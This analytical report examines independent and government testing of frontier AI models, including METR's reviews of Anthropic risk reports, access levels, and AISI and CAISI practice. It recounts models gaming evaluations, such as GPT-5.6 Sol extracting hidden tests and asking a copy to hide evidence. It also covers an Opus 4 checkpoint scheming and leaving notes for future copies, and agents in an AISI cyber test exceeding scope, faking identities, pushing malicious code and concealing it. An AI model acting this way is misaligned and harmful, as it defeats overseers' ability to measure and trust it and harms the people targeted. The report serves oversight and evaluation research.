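METR also disputed the reasoning that followed the survey. It argued that progress might speed up enormously, and increase the risks that worried Anthropic, even without full automation. For example, AI might run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of the research. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early sign of danger in other fields. It thought the assumption was probably right, but lacked the expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking to investigate it deeply.

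Anthropic privately gave METR more evidence, including results from monitoring its own pace of research, further benchmark results and examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes. This made METR somewhat more confident that the risk was low, but METR still thought it needed evidence from outside Anthropic.

METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been on sale for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field of science. On that basis, METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it stated that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone.

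METR wrote two versions of the review because Anthropic planned to correct the report. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and both versions on 27 April. In the original version, METR assessed the report as it stood that day, while in the updated one it assumed that Anthropic would make certain changes. Anthropic was expected to disclose the unanswered question and to add the survey's word "modest", which the report had left out, to its description of the tool improvements.

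In the updated version, METR therefore has no complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence. Someone who read only that version's summary would get a kinder impression of the report Anthropic first published. METR dealt with this by listing the removed complaints in an appendix and recommending the original version. This seems right, since a developer should get credit for fixing a mistake while the mistake stays on the record.

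Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. METR called the process a pilot and said it wanted developers in future reviews to have only the right to redact. The veto still makes the favourable parts of these reviews harder to interpret, because the public sees only the reviews that Anthropic allows. However, the May review is decent evidence that Anthropic will allow quite a lot to be published.

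### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the first two in separate documents and had very different access for each review.

Anthropic based its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Among other limitations, it acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, an objection METR had raised in both sabotage reviews.

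Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its argument more than its facts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summed up the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic again had a veto and the right to redact, and again made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its own methodology but did not change any conclusions.

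The November review of the section on automated research was much more thorough. It was part of METR's larger investigation, from mid-August to late October, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and algorithmic progress, and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

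The question was whether Anthropic's models had reached a threshold the company had set for itself. According to the August report, they had not. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

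METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger, but the second contradicts the more reassuring reading of the public report.

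Access to the private version was important here. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

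"Not yet by a factor of 2" may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but any such estimate is so uncertain that a threshold at 2 makes the difference between 1.97 and 2 look far more meaningful than it is. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers with only the public version could not have compared the two wordings.

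METR had to keep much of its own evidence private too. Its full report ran to about 100 pages. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

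Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was concerned about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy, and new safety and security measures.

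The roadmap argument is reasonable, but it does not settle who should decide. Anthropic made the decision itself, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Alternatively, someone without a commercial stake could see the whole document. Mowshowitz backed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

In 2025 METR could tell readers that the redactions were small and left out little of importance. A year later it could say only that a lot was missing and that METR had seen the missing material. This is still much better than an unexplained gap, but readers who cannot check Anthropic's evidence have to trust METR's judgement instead.

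### Reviews that come after release

None of these reviews could have stopped the release of the models they covered. METR's verdict on Opus 4 came about five months after the model went on sale. For Opus 4.6, the delay was about five weeks for sabotage and three months for automated research. The two reviews of the August report appeared in October and November and covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July.

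A late review can still improve the next report, and there are signs that it does. But METR's agreement in March and May partly depended on the delay. It was reassured because the public had used Opus 4.6 without serious incidents, and nobody has that evidence before a release. If Anthropic had asked for the May review in January, METR would probably have had to demand much more information or reject the conclusion. (It wrote that without the outside evidence it might have rated some of the problems as critical.)

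The same difficulty arises with models that a developer uses only internally. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic had three internal models in 2026 that were better than any the public had seen. A reviewer of such a model cannot draw reassurance from its use by millions of customers and has to rely much more on the developer's records.

Those records can be incomplete or wrong even if everyone is honest. METR couldn't verify the compute estimates in 2025, saw summaries of the follow-up conversations in the May review, and had only the report in October 2026. Its questions about chain-of-thought training worked because Anthropic was willing to recheck. A developer that wanted to mislead a reviewer could have repeated its first answer.

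Some of these terms have already changed. Jurkovic and colleagues expected future work to have different terms, and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that a METR team inside Anthropic can now publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

### The classifier gap

The August report also revealed a failure in an area that METR had not examined. Anthropic uses automated filters (classifiers) to block requests for help with biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the report, points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in these filters that it had not noticed earlier. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but not above "low".

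None of METR's five reviews covered these safeguards. The 2025 sabotage report explicitly excluded the risk of a model helping novices make biological weapons, and the March review was also about sabotage. In May METR said it had not reviewed the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. The last two reviews dealt with misalignment and automated research. A reader who knew only that "METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report" could easily have assumed that METR had reviewed these safeguards.

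It is unclear whether a review would have found the gap. If METR had sent a checklist asking whether the classifiers were working, Anthropic would presumably have said yes, because it believed they were. A reviewer might have done better by asking for proof, such as a log showing that the filters had screened each product every month, or by sending a few prohibited requests through each product and checking the responses. A follow-up request for proof led to the correction about chain-of-thought training. But a review that only assessed the written argument, like the one in October 2026, would probably have missed the gap.

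METR's early reviews were pilots that Anthropic joined voluntarily. METR's expertise is in autonomous AI rather than biology, so a specialist such as SecureBio would have been better placed to examine the classifiers.

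## Testing by private evaluators before release

A review of a risk report mostly checks what the developer has written, often months after the model went on sale. Private evaluators can also test the model itself before release, while the developer can still hold it back. What they can learn depends largely on how much of the model the developer lets them see.

### What each kind of access rules out

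*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access is full access. The evaluator can train the model further and examine its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The paper treats documents about how the developer built and tested the model as a separate kind of access, "outside-the-box", because an evaluator can have them without the weights.

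An evaluator using black-box tests can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but can't prove that there are no failures, because there are too many possible inputs to try. With more access, the evaluator can reject mistaken conclusions that black-box tests would leave open.

Evaluators with the least access can use only the public product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it provides evidence about the actual system and works the same way on any model. It also means evaluators don't have to rely on the developer's description. But if the product refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the evaluator can't tell whether the underlying model is capable of explaining it.

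Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it can do, because the evaluator won't mistake a refusal for inability. It can't show how well the safeguards work, so a full test needs versions with and without them.

Seeing a model's reasoning helps an evaluator avoid mistaking a correct answer for skill. A model might pass a coding task by finding the answer key, and its reasoning may reveal this when the finished code does not. However, Casper and colleagues warn that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models made them. Reasoning that appears honest is therefore much weaker evidence than reasoning that reveals cheating.

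By fine-tuning a model, evaluators can find dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden rather than removed. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. Testing this way matters most when attackers could also fine-tune the model, for instance because its weights are public or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

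An evaluator with access to a model's weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input would push the model towards failure. Attacks found this way often look like gibberish that no human tester would try, so a model that has withstood human testing may still be easy to break. The evaluator can also study what the model represents internally. For example, to check whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics, a black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery. Showing that the model does not internally represent whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence that it does not flatter them this way. These methods are imperfect, and in 2024 nobody knew how to apply them thoroughly to a large model.

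Internal documents help evaluators catch a different set of errors. Evaluators can check the training data for the test questions, since a high score is weak evidence of ability if the model had already seen them. They can also use records of the developer's own tests to decide where to look for what those tests missed. METR's correction about chain-of-thought training, described in the previous section, came from asking Anthropic about its training process, a question that prompting the model could not have settled.

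Casper and colleagues argue convincingly that more access permits stronger tests. But they relied on a survey of techniques and did not compare audits of the same model at different levels of access. Three of them worked at Apollo, which has an interest in evaluators getting more access.

### The security cost

More access also creates more ways for someone to steal or misuse the model. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to map those risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

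They use three access levels: AL1 (black-box with basic documentation), AL2 (grey-box, which can include fine-tuning and the raw chain of thought) and AL3 (white-box with comprehensive documentation). In a matrix, they rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The table lists the risks they rate as high.

| Type of access | Levels | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | AL1–AL2 | Getting past safeguards |
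| Reading the weights and other internals | AL2–AL3 | Model theft; accidental exposure |
| Changing the model, including fine-tuning | AL2–AL3 | Tampering; getting past safeguards; use as a weapon; access that outlasts the agreement |
| System settings | AL1–AL2 | None |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Someone rebuilding the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | AL1–AL2 | Accidental exposure |
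| Connected tools and software | AL1–AL2 | Access that outlasts the agreement |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the agreement |

A "high" rating means the access would be a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. It does not mean that the attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

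Few of their real examples involve evaluators. The closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. But attackers do target evaluators. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes nobody accessed sensitive information.

The LLaMA leak was possible because copies of the model had left Meta, but an evaluator doesn't need a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators could run white-box tests remotely on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts could impose the confidentiality duties that financial auditors accept. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors for some kinds of leak, since developers regularly hire researchers from competitors. Hurel and colleagues recommend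 similar controls, such as credentials that expire automatically, session logs and computing environments that block exports.

So security is a good reason to control how an evaluator accesses the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse access. But the controls take money and staff time, and how to provide remote access flexible enough for rigorous tests was still an open research problem in 2024.

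### What developers think outsiders are for

The Frontier Model Forum's report describes three uses for outside assessment. An outsider can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test a safety claim with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum says this work can complement internal safety processes but does not replace them.

The Forum recommends giving assessors access to "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. It suggests that outsiders who design their own tests may need only a representative version of the model and existing documents. It says a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful".

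Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to request only what their test requires, which is ordinary security practice. The disagreement is over who decides what a test requires. Under the Forum's approach, the developer largely decides this, and it also decides when to involve outsiders and how deeply they should look. A developer that wanted a shallow test could arrange one without obviously breaking the Forum's advice. The Forum also says that sufficiently independent staff inside the company could carry out open-ended assessments, which they might do well, although the developer would still pay their salaries.

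The Forum acknowledges that repeating a developer's test can require a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to provide. It also warns that new outside tests take substantial time and money, and that few people know both AI evaluation and a field such as biosecurity.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

Even fairly good access may not produce a clear measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given it API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. METR also got the raw chain of thought, a guide to the Codex software for running the model, and updated answers to a questionnaire from its pilot Frontier Risk Report. METR did not say how long it had for the test.

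METR tried to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon. A model's success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which it reaches 50%. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such runs:

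| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten of the longest tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator drops those runs and 80% if cheating counts as success. In the first case the rate is below 50%, so the time horizon is shorter than these tasks. In the other two it is still above 50%, so the evaluator has to extend the curve beyond the longest task to guess where it would fall to 50%. A small change in the slope can then shift the estimated time horizon by hundreds of hours.

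None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, which might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test, a skill that may be dangerous but is not the one METR wanted to measure.

METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. The top of the range for Sol is eight times the bottom under the usual rule, and almost 900 times if METR excludes the cheating. By comparison, in November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom.

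METR published all three estimates, so readers can see how much the choice of method matters. An evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI could have published only the 11.3-hour estimate and truthfully called it the result of its standard method.

METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. This judgement is reasonable but relies heavily on the developer's own figures. METR's verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max similarly relied on OpenAI. METR described that model as having no risk-critical changes in its architecture or training incentives, which an evaluator can't see by sending it prompts.

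METR also saw signs of misbehaviour, and OpenAI told it about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch and report fairly open misbehaviour, it would probably also catch something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that behaved better, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This makes sense, but it means that neither a bad result nor a good one can establish whether a model is safe. METR acknowledged that checking whether a model had learned to avoid detection would require deep access to internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing does not provide.

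OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

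### Ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for 10 business days in September 2026 and took no payment. It wanted to know whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It used five tasks, including a test of conceptual reasoning and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

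Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. The card adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

METR explicitly stated that its evaluation was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, although readers could easily take the finding as METR's confirmation that Anthropic was below the threshold of a doubling. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not assess the model's alignment. About six weeks later, after a much longer investigation, it judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a test of one model's abilities can't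 by itself show how fast a whole company is working.

METR drafted the summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This right to edit is broader than a right to remove secrets, and the public can't see what, if anything, Anthropic changed, but METR could have refused to approve a misleading version. Unlike OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic also named METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, in its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

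### Limits that independence does not remove

An evaluator with no ties to the developer would still have had trouble with Sol's cheating. The evaluator would also face evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognizes that someone is testing it.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. But Apollo and OpenAI researchers found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that models often did mention being tested in their reasoning, and that this awareness made them less likely to act covertly.

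Test awareness was still a problem in 2026. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, and Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning effort. These results can't be compared with Needham's because they include only awareness that a model expresses unprompted.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* claims that one advantage of black-box audits is that their results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee fails if the model can distinguish an audit from real use.

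Better access can help evaluators test models that recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that misbehaviour increased in some tests after it suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. An outsider with only API access could not have run that experiment. More realistic tests may also help, but only until models learn to recognise those too.

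Time is the other constraint. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, much longer than the three days Apollo and four days SecureBio had for Astra, but half the 20 that the AEF-1 guidance suggests. Evaluators can build most of their tests in advance, but they can't prepare for surprises in the same way. An evaluator might find on day six that the model has been cheating, and want to replace the affected tasks with new ones that take a specialist two weeks. Having one person complete just one of them for comparison would take another ten business days.

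However, longer testing windows would not solve everything. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated models that were already public, so they had no launch deadline. They still found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### Has outside testing changed a release?

To show that an outside test changed a release, one would need to know what the developer's release plans were before the test. The evaluator would also have to find something the developer did not already know, and the developer would have to delay, change or cancel the release because of it.

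According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo tested an early checkpoint of the model in 2025 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, either inside the company or to the public. The checkpoint tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

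Anthropic did not release that checkpoint. It believed the behaviour came largely from the early model's willingness to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives a model), and it changed the training to reduce this. It released a later version in May 2025. Anthropic had not asked Apollo to repeat the assessment on the final model, but was confident from its own tests that the model behaved roughly like others already on the market.

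This may have been a success for outside testing, but Anthropic said its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo. Developers also normally keep training early checkpoints before release. Apollo's warning at least made the problem public, in much stronger language than developers usually use about their own models.

Leaving aside tests by government institutes, the other cases in this report provide weaker evidence:

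| Model and evaluator | Outside finding | What the developer did | Evidence of a changed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ARC | Early versions ineffective at copying themselves | Released it | None; the finding was favourable |
| Claude Opus 4, Apollo | Advised against deploying an early checkpoint | Changed the training and released a later version | Partial; Anthropic had seen similar behaviour itself |
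| gpt-oss, METR | Recommended changes to OpenAI's experiments | Followed up on the recommendations | None; the effect was on the experiments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | No robust time horizon, but below the Critical threshold | Released it | None; the conclusion was favourable |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo | Low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way | Released it and printed the caveat | None; an inconclusive test did not stop the release |
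| Claude Opus 5.5, METR | Consistent with Anthropic's assessment, according to Anthropic | Released it | None; the finding was favourable |

Astra is the most informative of these cases. Apollo considered its own test of the model inconclusive, which should have led to more testing if outside alignment tests were a condition of release. OpenAI had other evidence and may have been right to proceed, but the model evidently didn't have to pass Apollo's test.

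The lack of proven cases could partly reflect secrecy. A developer may fix a problem that an evaluator reports without disclosing it, and the contract may prevent the evaluator from mentioning it. System cards rarely make this clear. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the model "informed by the testing described here", which does not separate outside tests from its own. System cards would be much more useful if they briefly listed, with dates, what each evaluator reported and what the company changed as a result.

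Evaluators have also had few chances to change a release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023. Twelve came from partnerships with developers, all on OpenAI or Anthropic models. METR did the other three without the developers' involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

Apollo's advice about Opus 4 also covered use inside Anthropic, and a test timed for a public launch may come too late to affect that use. In January 2025 METR argued that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released to the public. A developer's staff may use a model for months before an outside evaluator gets ten days to test it.

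## Testing by government institutes

Government institutes run many of the same tests as private evaluators, but taxpayers fund them, so they don't depend on contracts from developers. The two best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. By late 2026, AISI was about to get more money and had published a detailed account of its most alarming test, while CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing.

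### How the two institutes work

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its two directors signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and as a "trusted testing partner" it can switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests. It publishes some findings itself, and others appear in developers' system cards.

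CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. As of May 2026, no law had given it permanent legal standing, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but CAISI is still the more familiar name.

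CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). CAISI's leadership is also much less stable. The US administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also its acting director.

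CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, which can take place in classified facilities.

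NIST says the agreements are meant to support information-sharing, encourage voluntary product improvements and help the government understand what AI can do, but it does not mention informing the public. The government renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan, so a change of policy can alter the terms of testing.

Both institutes belong to an international network. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's guidance for outside evaluators.

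### Flaws in ChatGPT Agent

The clearest example of government testing improving a product is from 2025, when both institutes worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. In September, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in the agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

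The CAISI case is stronger evidence that outside testing has an effect than most of the private cases in the previous section. OpenAI would presumably have fixed the two flaws already if it had known about them, so it probably fixed them because of CAISI's findings. But the findings only led to changes in a product and did not stop or delay a release.

The two security flaws that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent were the kind of findings a developer wants, because such flaws can hurt customers and OpenAI could fix these two in a day. A finding that a model was too dangerous to sell would be much more expensive to act on, and OpenAI might respond quite differently. The ChatGPT Agent work therefore shows that government testers can be competent and useful, but it doesn't show what happens when their findings threaten a launch.

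### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test that went wrong. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

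AISI had left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran on virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems.

In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code.

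Both of Sol's actions came from one run, 3% of its total, while Mythos 5's came from nine runs, 21% of its total. The runs were not independent, so these percentages are a poor guide to how the two models compare. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

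AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. It could not be sure when the agents understood that they were acting on real people, or to what extent they believed they were still in a fictional test. AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone.

In the report, AISI acknowledges its own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to stay off the live internet or to avoid manipulating people. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

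AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour. It has since promised live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and is checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

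A privately funded evaluator could have made all of those mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that testers who check only the final answer can miss a serious mistake along the way. In this case, a table of how often each model solved the challenge would not have shown the fake identities.

This incident seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, although the law firm Pinsent Masons says some commentators suspected that reports of AI agents going rogue were meant to show off the developers' new tools. AISI published a 35-page technical report that makes its own procedures look bad, and GitHub, where much of the incident happened, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. AISI also plans to have METR review the incident, although the two were still discussing the scope when AISI published its report.

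An institute whose job is to find dangers has some reason to make them sound important, especially a few months before a budget. This would bias it in the opposite direction from a paid evaluator. AISI guarded against this fairly well by stressing that it had seen a few events under unusual conditions and could not say how likely they were elsewhere.

### AISI's own report and OpenAI's card

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published soon afterwards, summarises an AISI test of very similar behaviour. That test was a simulation, so the two documents describe different runs. Comparing them can show what a reader learns from each kind of publication, but not whether OpenAI removed anything.

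| | AISI's report on the July incident | OpenAI's passage on AISI's Astra test |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Live internet | Simulation |
| Models | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and five others | Astra, with no figure for Sol |
| Result | Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 with clearer instructions |
| Hacking filters | Off | Not stated |
| Timing | Behaviour from 25 to 28 July | Not stated |
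| Limitations | Faulty prompts, no live monitoring, few events | Artificial setting, narrow range of behaviours, limited time |

OpenAI disclosed an unfavourable result and AISI's warnings about it. The lack of a figure for Sol is a more serious problem. AISI's August report includes Sol, but in a different test with too few runs to make up for the missing figure.

AISI suspected that its agents had misbehaved in July partly because nobody had told them what was off limits. In the later simulation, instructions that more explicitly ruled out internet access cut Astra's rate of attacks from 12% to 0.4%. This supports AISI's explanation, at least for Astra, although the model may have recognised the simulation. The result also suggests that clear instructions are an easy precaution, but that evaluators should not rely on them alone, because two runs still ended in an attack.

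Someone who read only the card would see the drop but might not realise that agents had already tried something similar on real people. An institute's findings usually lack this context when they appear only in a developer's card, because a card covers one company's model. AISI can also compare models from competing developers, which the developers themselves have little reason to do.

### How CAISI stopped publishing

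CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including significant security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. That changed after Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 setting up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack.

The order gives the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency. Its director decides which models are "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developers of these models to provide them for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. Developers submit their models voluntarily, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes.

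The order could give government testers 30 days, or about 21 business days, which is much longer than private evaluators had with Astra. But the public may never learn what the government finds. The NSA's director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

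Later that month, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo. On 30 June, Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI helped other researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models through its work. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had still not resumed publication. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

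The US government has kept its framework for testing frontier models private, as well as the results. It finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

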